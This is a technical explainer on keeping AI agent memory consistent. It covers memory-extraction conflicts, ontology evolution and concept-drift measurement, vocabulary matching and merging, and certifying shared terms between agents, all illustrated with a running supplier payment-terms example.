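Memory systems often lost part of a conflict when extracting entries from conversations, before the model saw it. Letta kept the full conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-mem in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%. A model that receives only one side can give a sensible answer with no reason to doubt it.

The researchers also tried a prompt that has the model decide, before writing its response, whether to commit to an answer, give a conditional one, ask, verify, wait or suggest a trial the user can easily reverse. This made three models more appropriately cautious, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses left out more of the relevant information, so its overall score hardly changed. For the September invoice, such a response might give both periods, ask whether the order counts as large, and suggest paying by 1 October if no one can find out in time.

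Yang and colleagues designed every case to have no single answer, so the benchmark can't show how common such conflicts are in real memories. It also does not penalise an agent for raising doubts about conflicts that have a clear answer. An agent that asked about every conflict could score well and still be tiresome to use, especially if most conflicts come from ordinary stale facts.

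## Changing a vocabulary without breaking old entries

Before a program can choose between conflicting claims, it has to detect that they are about the same thing. If it groups claims by name, it will never compare Norden's entries under payment_terms and invoice_due. A team could merge the two names, but this would affect every entry that uses either one, including entries nobody on the team has read. Researchers in ontology evolution study how to make such changes without altering what the old entries mean.

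### Why ontologies are harder to change than databases

A database schema is the list of tables and columns in a database. When an engineer renames a column, a script can usually convert every row at once, and a program that still uses the old name fails with an error. Natalya Noy and Michel Klein argued in *Ontology Evolution: Not the Same as Schema Evolution* (2004) that ontologies are harder to change. Other people often reuse an ontology without telling the people who built it, so nobody has a full list of the data and programs that depend on it. An ontology's rules also determine what follows from the data, so changing a rule can alter the meaning of entries whose text stays the same.

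Suppose a team redefines payment_terms from days after the invoice date to days after delivery. The triple (Norden, payment_terms, 30 days) looks the same, but if the goods for an invoice dated 1 September arrive on 8 September, the due date moves from 1 October to 8 October.

The company that owns an agent's memory can convert all the entries to a new name, as it could in a database. However, the old name may survive in prompts, saved summaries and other agents' notes, where a conversion script would not find it. An agent that reads the old name there may start using it again.

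### Five basic changes

| Change | What happens to old entries | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Add a term | They keep their names, even if the new term fits better | Remove the term and refile its entries |
| Rename a term | They all move to the new name | Change the name back |
| Merge two terms | They all end up under one name | Use a record of each entry's original name |
| Split a term | Someone has to decide where each one belongs | Merge the new terms |
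| Retire a term | They stay readable, but agents stop using the term | Bring the term back |

A team can undo a rename if the new name wasn't already in use, because each new name then comes from exactly one old name. Renaming invoice_due to payment_terms in a store that already has payment_terms merges the two, and afterwards an entry under payment_terms could have come from either name.

Splitting a term can be hard, although the split is easy to undo. If a team splits payment_terms into standing terms and terms for a single order, someone has to decide which kind Norden's 45 days are, and the triple doesn't show which.

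Retiring a term is safer than deleting it, because deletion leaves old entries with a name that nobody can look up. *OM4OV* (Qiang, Taylor and Wang, 2024) describes markers in OWL, a standard ontology language, that label a class or predicate as retired but keep it in the ontology.

### Merging Norden's two predicates

Merging payment_terms and invoice_due is safe only if both names mean the same thing in every entry. They do in the March and June entries, but the October entry gives the 12 days remaining until an invoice is due. After a merge, an agent might mistake the 12 days for Norden's newest payment term and pay an invoice far too early.

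Nobody could reverse this merge from the merged entries alone. Keeping each entry's original name would let a team undo the merge, but it would not separate the June entry from the October one, because both used invoice_due. To separate them, the team would also need to know which agent wrote each entry or what document it came from. The right order is to split invoice_due first, by moving the October entry to a name such as days_until_due, and then merge the rest.

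A merge also becomes harder to undo over time, because agents write new entries under the merged name only. These entries have no original name to restore, so someone would have to sort them by reading their sources.

A team can avoid some of this by keeping the stored names and adding a statement that the two predicates mean the same thing. Searches then return entries under both names, and deleting the statement undoes the merge. But such statements can chain together and spread mistakes, as the identity links between web databases did. Deleting a wrong one doesn't withdraw conclusions that agents have already drawn from it.

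### Measuring whether a concept has changed

Before changing a vocabulary, a team needs to know which terms have drifted. *Concept drift and how to identify it* (Wang, Schlobach and Klein, 2011) divides a concept's meaning into its label, its definition and its members. All three have changed for the European Union. The label was once "European Community", the definition grew from economic cooperation to a political union, and the membership rose from six countries to 27 by 2007.

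This division separates the two kinds of vocabulary drift. Naming drift changes only the label, while meaning drift keeps the label but changes its definition or members. A predicate's members are the facts stored under it, so the meaning of invoice_due began to drift with the October entry.

Whether a concept has changed or been replaced by a new one depends partly on what counts as the same concept, so Wang, Schlobach and Klein offer two methods. One assumes that a concept keeps its identity and measures how much each part of it changes. The other treats every version as a separate concept and links it to the most similar concept in the next version. If matching by label gives one later concept and matching by members gives another, the original has split. They tried the methods on political, legal, biomedical and general vocabularies. Experts found some of the results useful in three of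 the four cases, but this was not a formal evaluation.

Capobianco, Cavaliere and Senatore (2020), in *OntoDrift*, turn the idea into a score. For each part of a concept, they compare the old set A with the new set B:

similarity = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of items in both divided by the number in either. When the European Union grew from 25 to 27 countries, the similarity between the old and new membership lists was 25/27, or 0.93. The similarity between the list of six founders and the later list of 27 is 6/27, or 0.22.

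The score depends on which parts of a concept a tool compares. Capobianco and colleagues compared two versions of an ontology for cataloguing artworks. An earlier tool rated the concept "Equipment" as unchanged because its label, properties and members were the same. OntoDrift gave it 0.43 because it also compared the broader, narrower and equivalent classes, most of which had changed. Those changes could affect an agent that searches for everything under a broader class, but the score doesn't show whether anyone now uses "Equipment" differently.

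Growth can also look like drift. Two versions of DBpedia, a knowledge graph drawn from Wikipedia, had a similarity of 0.66 on the concepts they shared, but 0.22 when the score also counted concepts that appeared in only one version. Likewise, if payment_terms grows from 100 to 400 correct entries, the similarity between its old and new sets of entries falls to 0.25, although its meaning hasn't changed.

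Fokkens, ter Braake and colleagues argue in *On the Semantics of Concept Drift* that only a change in definition counts as concept drift. The birth of a pig changes the set of all pigs but not the concept of a pig. They concede that a concept's members sometimes help define it, as with the European Union. They distinguish drift from replacement, in which a word comes to name a different concept, as "cute" did when its meaning changed from "clever" to "attractive". By this standard, the change in invoice_due's meaning is closer to replacement, because days allowed and days remaining are different quantities.

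Fokkens and colleagues' definition is clearer, but it is hard to apply to agent memory because models often invent predicates without defining them, so the entries are the only evidence of what the predicates mean. Fokkens and colleagues also separate changes in the world from corrections to an ontology, much as belief revision separates update from revision. A team that records which of these happened can tell whether old entries were right when an agent wrote them.

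### Matching two versions of a vocabulary

Sometimes a team has an old and a new vocabulary but no record of what changed between them. This could happen after a switch to a model that invents different names. Qiang and colleagues sort the terms in two versions into four groups:

- **Remain:** the term is the same in both versions.
- **Update:** the term has a new name or different relations to other terms.
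- **Add:** the term appears only in the new version.
- **Delete:** the term appears only in the old version.

A program compares the terms in the two versions and accepts a match if their similarity reaches a threshold. In one example, "Start_of_conference" in an old conference ontology and "startDate" in the new one have a similarity of 0.80. At a threshold of 0.80, the program treats this as a rename. At 0.90, it reports a deleted term and an unrelated new one. In an agent's memory, a missed rename would leave the old facts under a name that agents no longer look up, while a wrong match would file them under a term with another meaning.

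The researchers had no suitable benchmark, so they made one by altering copies of 11 ontologies about anatomy, conferences and materials science. They changed up to a quarter of the terms, using equivalent terms from related ontologies. Their system, which ran on a small Llama model, recognised almost all the unchanged terms and did fairly well on additions and deletions. It did worst on updates, which matter most for keeping old facts in use.

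An overall score can hide poor matching of renamed terms, because most terms don't change between versions. Suppose 900 terms stay the same and 100 get new names. A program that matches every unchanged term but only 40 of the renamed ones would still find 94% of the matches.

Some of the errors were debatable. The reference answer changed "dealsWith" to "hasSubjectArea", but the system matched it to a relation about reviewing papers. At a conference, "deals with" could mean either, and a reader could tell which only by checking the entries.

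The program found more of the updated terms when both versions already had links to a third ontology. If an old term and a new term both match the same term in that ontology, the program can infer that they match each other, but any wrong link to the third ontology would carry over. Qiang and colleagues couldn't test this method on Brick, an ontology for buildings, because its links to other ontologies were too incomplete.

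Brick's handwritten change logs also sometimes disagreed with the differences between its versions. A team that changes its own vocabulary through a program can record each change automatically, which is more reliable than writing a log by hand or guessing the changes later.

### Merging names automatically

A store in which models choose their own predicates can have hundreds of names, too many for people to compare in pairs. *AutoOntic*, a system that builds an ontology from text, automates this work. Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues (2026), in *AutoOntic*, describe the main steps:

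1. A language model extracts facts from the text and names the relations and types freely.
2. A program groups names with similar meanings, using embeddings.
3. A model reads each group and decides whether to merge the names or keep some of them apart.
4. The program groups the remaining names again, for up to five rounds or until the list stops shrinking.

Merging terms by similarity alone would combine too many of them. "Documentary film" and "film" are close in meaning and appear in the same kinds of facts, but a documentary is only one kind of film. The prompt therefore instructs the model to merge only true synonyms, such as "movie" and "film". The system can also merge a relation with its reverse, such as "directed" and "was directed by". It then has to swap the subject and object in one set of facts, or the film would appear to have directed the person.

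When the model compares types, it also gets the relations in which each type most often occurs. It doesn't get this evidence when it compares relations, so for payment_terms and invoice_due it would have to rely mainly on the names, which don't show that one agent used invoice_due for the days remaining.

The researchers compared the resulting types with two sets of human-made ontologies. The percentages below cover the facts that AutoOntic recovered, and the ranges span two models and both subjects and objects.

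| Reference ontologies | Same type | Broader or narrower type | Unrelated type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata-TekGen | 54–59% | 32–39% | 6–9% |
| DBpedia-WebNLG | 27–42% | 46–61% | 11–12% |

A broader type is often harmless, except in searches that need the exact category. The errors also grew when the system used the types to infer rules about what each relation can connect. On Wikidata-TekGen, only 9% to 12% of the types in these rules matched the reference exactly, and 36% to 54% were unrelated to it. The system infers each rule from all the facts that use a relation, so a few badly chosen types can make the rule wrong for all of them.

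The graph was still useful after merging. In a separate test of 1,500 facts from short essays, a search of AutoOntic's graph recovered 86%, compared with 82% for KGGen, which builds no hierarchy. The two systems differ in several ways, so the test doesn't show which step helped.

These figures measure the finished types and the search results, not how often a merge joined two different concepts. Even a low rate of wrong merges could do a lot of damage if one involved a common name. For example, one mistake in 50 merges would be an error rate of 2%, but it could affect 40% of the entries. Reviewers should therefore start with proposed merges that involve the names agents use most.

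### Testing whether two agents mean the same thing

Matching and merging programs work from names and entries. Checking how agents use a term detects meaning drift more directly. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one agent telling another to "flag high-risk cases". If the first agent means cases that raise any concern and the second takes it to mean only severe ones, the second will miss cases the first wanted flagged, while both appear to follow the same policy.

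Their test certifies terms that two agents use in nearly the same way:

1. Both agents see the same events, such as a set of invoices, and judge whether a term applies to each one. They can answer yes, no or neutral.
2. A program saves every answer in a log that outsiders can check.
3. It counts the events on which both agents answered yes or no, and the share of these on which they contradicted each other.
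4. It calculates an upper bound on the true rate of contradiction, using the Wilson interval.
5. It certifies the term if the bound is no higher than a chosen threshold and the agents gave enough definite answers to compare.

The agents then use only certified terms for decisions that require agreement. With a threshold of 5% and 95% confidence, a term needs at least 52 comparisons to pass if the agents never contradict each other, and at least 87 if they contradict each other once. A term with two contradictions in 100 comparisons would fail, even though its observed rate of 2% is below the threshold.

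Schoenegger and colleagues first simulated two agents that shared six colour terms. Each run used 400 events for certification and 600 to measure how often the agents disagreed afterwards. The simulation added random errors that made even identical agents contradict each other about 2% of the time.

| Difference between the agents | Disagreement using all terms | Disagreement using certified terms | Average number of certified terms |
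|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors only | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 of 6 |
| Moderate drift | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 of 6 |
| High divergence | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 of 6 |

Under moderate drift, certification removed practically all the disagreement caused by different meanings, since about 2% was due to random errors. But it also shrank the vocabulary. Even when the agents meant the same things, more than two of the six terms failed certification on average, because the samples were often too small to show that the true rate was below 5%.

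Under high divergence, 95 of the 100 runs certified no terms, so the 1.8% presumably comes from the other five. The test correctly showed that the agents shared almost no vocabulary, but it left them with almost no words to use.

### Testing again after a change

A certificate can become outdated when one agent gets a new model or prompt. In another simulation, one agent's use of a term changed in round 10 of 50. With the original list of certified terms, disagreement rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. This average is below the 5% threshold, but disagreement on the changed term was about 13% if the agents used all the terms equally often.

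Retesting the terms on new events identified the changed term and removed it. Disagreement returned to about 2%, and the average list shrank from 4.4 terms to 3.5. Until the next test, though, the agents would have kept using the changed term.

The researchers also simulated renegotiation, a way to recover lost terms. The agent that has given more definite answers about a term keeps its meaning, the other agent adopts it, and the program tests the term again. This brought the list back to 4.0 terms. But the agent that uses a term most is not always right. If the agent that sends payment reminders uses invoice_due every day to mean days remaining, the accounts agent would adopt that meaning, and its own older entries would become misleading. The researchers describe renegotiation as only a sketch of a solution.

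### Results with language models

To test real language models, Schoenegger and colleagues trained two versions of a small Qwen model to moderate online content. Each version learned from 150 examples, with labels in different proportions so that the two would apply them differently. Only two of the six terms, "benign" and "sensitive", passed the 6% threshold. Disagreement fell from 5.3% with all six terms to 2.6% with these two.

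The final measurement used 50 events and two terms, which allows at most 100 comparisons. The 2.6% therefore probably represents only one or two contradictions, and the true reduction could be much larger or smaller. The terms that failed included "harmful" and "escalate", which are hard to leave out of a moderation system.

The 95% confidence level means that a term with too much disagreement has at most a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean that 95% of the certified terms are good. If a team tests 500 terms that are all slightly above the disagreement threshold, up to about 25 could pass. Terms with much more disagreement would rarely pass.

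Another gap is that the test doesn't count a yes from one agent and a neutral answer from the other as a contradiction. In the simulations, the agents needed comparable answers on only 10% of the events where at least one had a definite view, so they could differ widely about when a term was relevant. The test also judges terms separately, so "high" and "risk" could both pass even if the agents disagree about "high-risk".

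It covers only two agents at a time, and ten agents form 45 pairs. Combining certificates also weakens the guarantee. If agents A and B contradict each other on 5% of events, and B and C on another 5%, then A and C could contradict each other on 10%.

### Agreement is not correctness

Two agents can agree on a wrong meaning. If both run on the same model and interpret invoice_due as the number of days remaining, they could agree on every invoice, and the term would pass the test despite the error. Agreement among related agents caused the same problem for the truth discovery methods.

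A team could reduce this risk by including events with known answers. For example, an accountant could judge 100 invoices, and the program could compare each agent's answers with the accountant's instead of with another agent's. The comparison would show whether each agent uses the term as the company does, as long as the invoices include the unusual cases that cause trouble.

The saved answers could also help when a company replaces a model. The new model could judge the same events as the old one, and frequent disagreement over a term would be a warning about the old model's entries that use it. This would work only if the team had saved the old model's answers before retiring it, and nobody appears to have tested it on a real memory store.

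### One vocabulary or several

All these methods are meant to make agents use the same terms in the same way. Researchers disagree about how much an agent's memory needs a single vocabulary.

Tzitzikas and colleagues argue for a shared vocabulary in the joint statement from the Olympia summit. They see ontologies and knowledge graphs as a layer that makes memory more reliable, alongside other kinds of store. A shared ontology gives people and agents the same identifiers and lets a program check entries against common rules. This suits payment terms well, because the purchasing, accounts and reminder agents all need the same due date, and an auditor should be able to trace it to the contract.

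The main burden is maintenance. Someone has to decide how much the ontology should cover, take responsibility for its accuracy and update it as the business changes. According to the statement, companies rarely have the procedures that standards bodies use for this. The statement treats knowledge as continuously changing and doesn't call for a fixed ontology. Its panel doubted that all the layers of an agent's memory could ever be fully consistent.

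*Rashomon Memory* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) proposes a separate vocabulary and knowledge graph for each goal. In its example, a company gives a client a 15% discount. The client-relations agent stores this as a sign of trust, the risk agent as a precedent for other clients, and the finance agent as a loss of margin. All three can be right, and a single category would hide information that one of them needs.

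When someone asks a question, each agent proposes an interpretation and can challenge another agent's as misleading. A fixed rule accepts the interpretations that nobody has challenged, along with any whose challengers are all challenged by an accepted one. In a demonstration with three agents and four questions, the rule accepted only the risk agent's interpretation of a question about risk exposure. For a question about how to prepare for the next client meeting, each agent challenged the other two, so the system showed all three interpretations and explained the disagreement.

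This design needs many calls to a language model. Storing eight observations took 37, and each question took up to seven more. With ten agents that review one another's answers in pairs, a question would take 101 calls. Sadowski and Chudziak did not compare the design with a simpler memory and do not claim that it works better. They also say that factual questions don't benefit from several interpretations, and that areas with definite facts or legal duties may need a single record.

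Separate vocabularies also create more places where drift can occur. Each agent keeps only what suits its goal, and the shared log of raw observations is temporary. If the company later prioritizes profit over growth, the relationship agent can't recover the margin figures it left out. Keeping the raw episodes would solve this but would take more storage.

The two proposals fit different kinds of information. Norden's standing payment period has one correct value at any time, or one for each type of order, so separate versions of it would only confuse people. But whether Norden is a good supplier can depend on how much someone values price, risk or delivery. A company could share names, dates and amounts while letting each agent keep its own judgements.

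Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *5W1H+Which*, suggest a compromise that would also make wrong merges easier to undo. Their design stores each source's statement separately from the ontology terms linked to it. Each link records the ontology version and the conditions under which the link applies. For Norden, the store would keep the statement that the June invoice allows 45 days for that order and link it to payment_terms. If the link was wrong, the team could remove it without changing the statement. A statement with no link would still appear in searches, but a program couldn't use it for formal reasoning.

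Liu and colleagues have proposed this design but have not run experiments on it. It would also add work, because a person or program would have to recheck the affected links whenever the ontology changes. A store with thousands of entries under payment_terms could need thousands of checks after one new definition.
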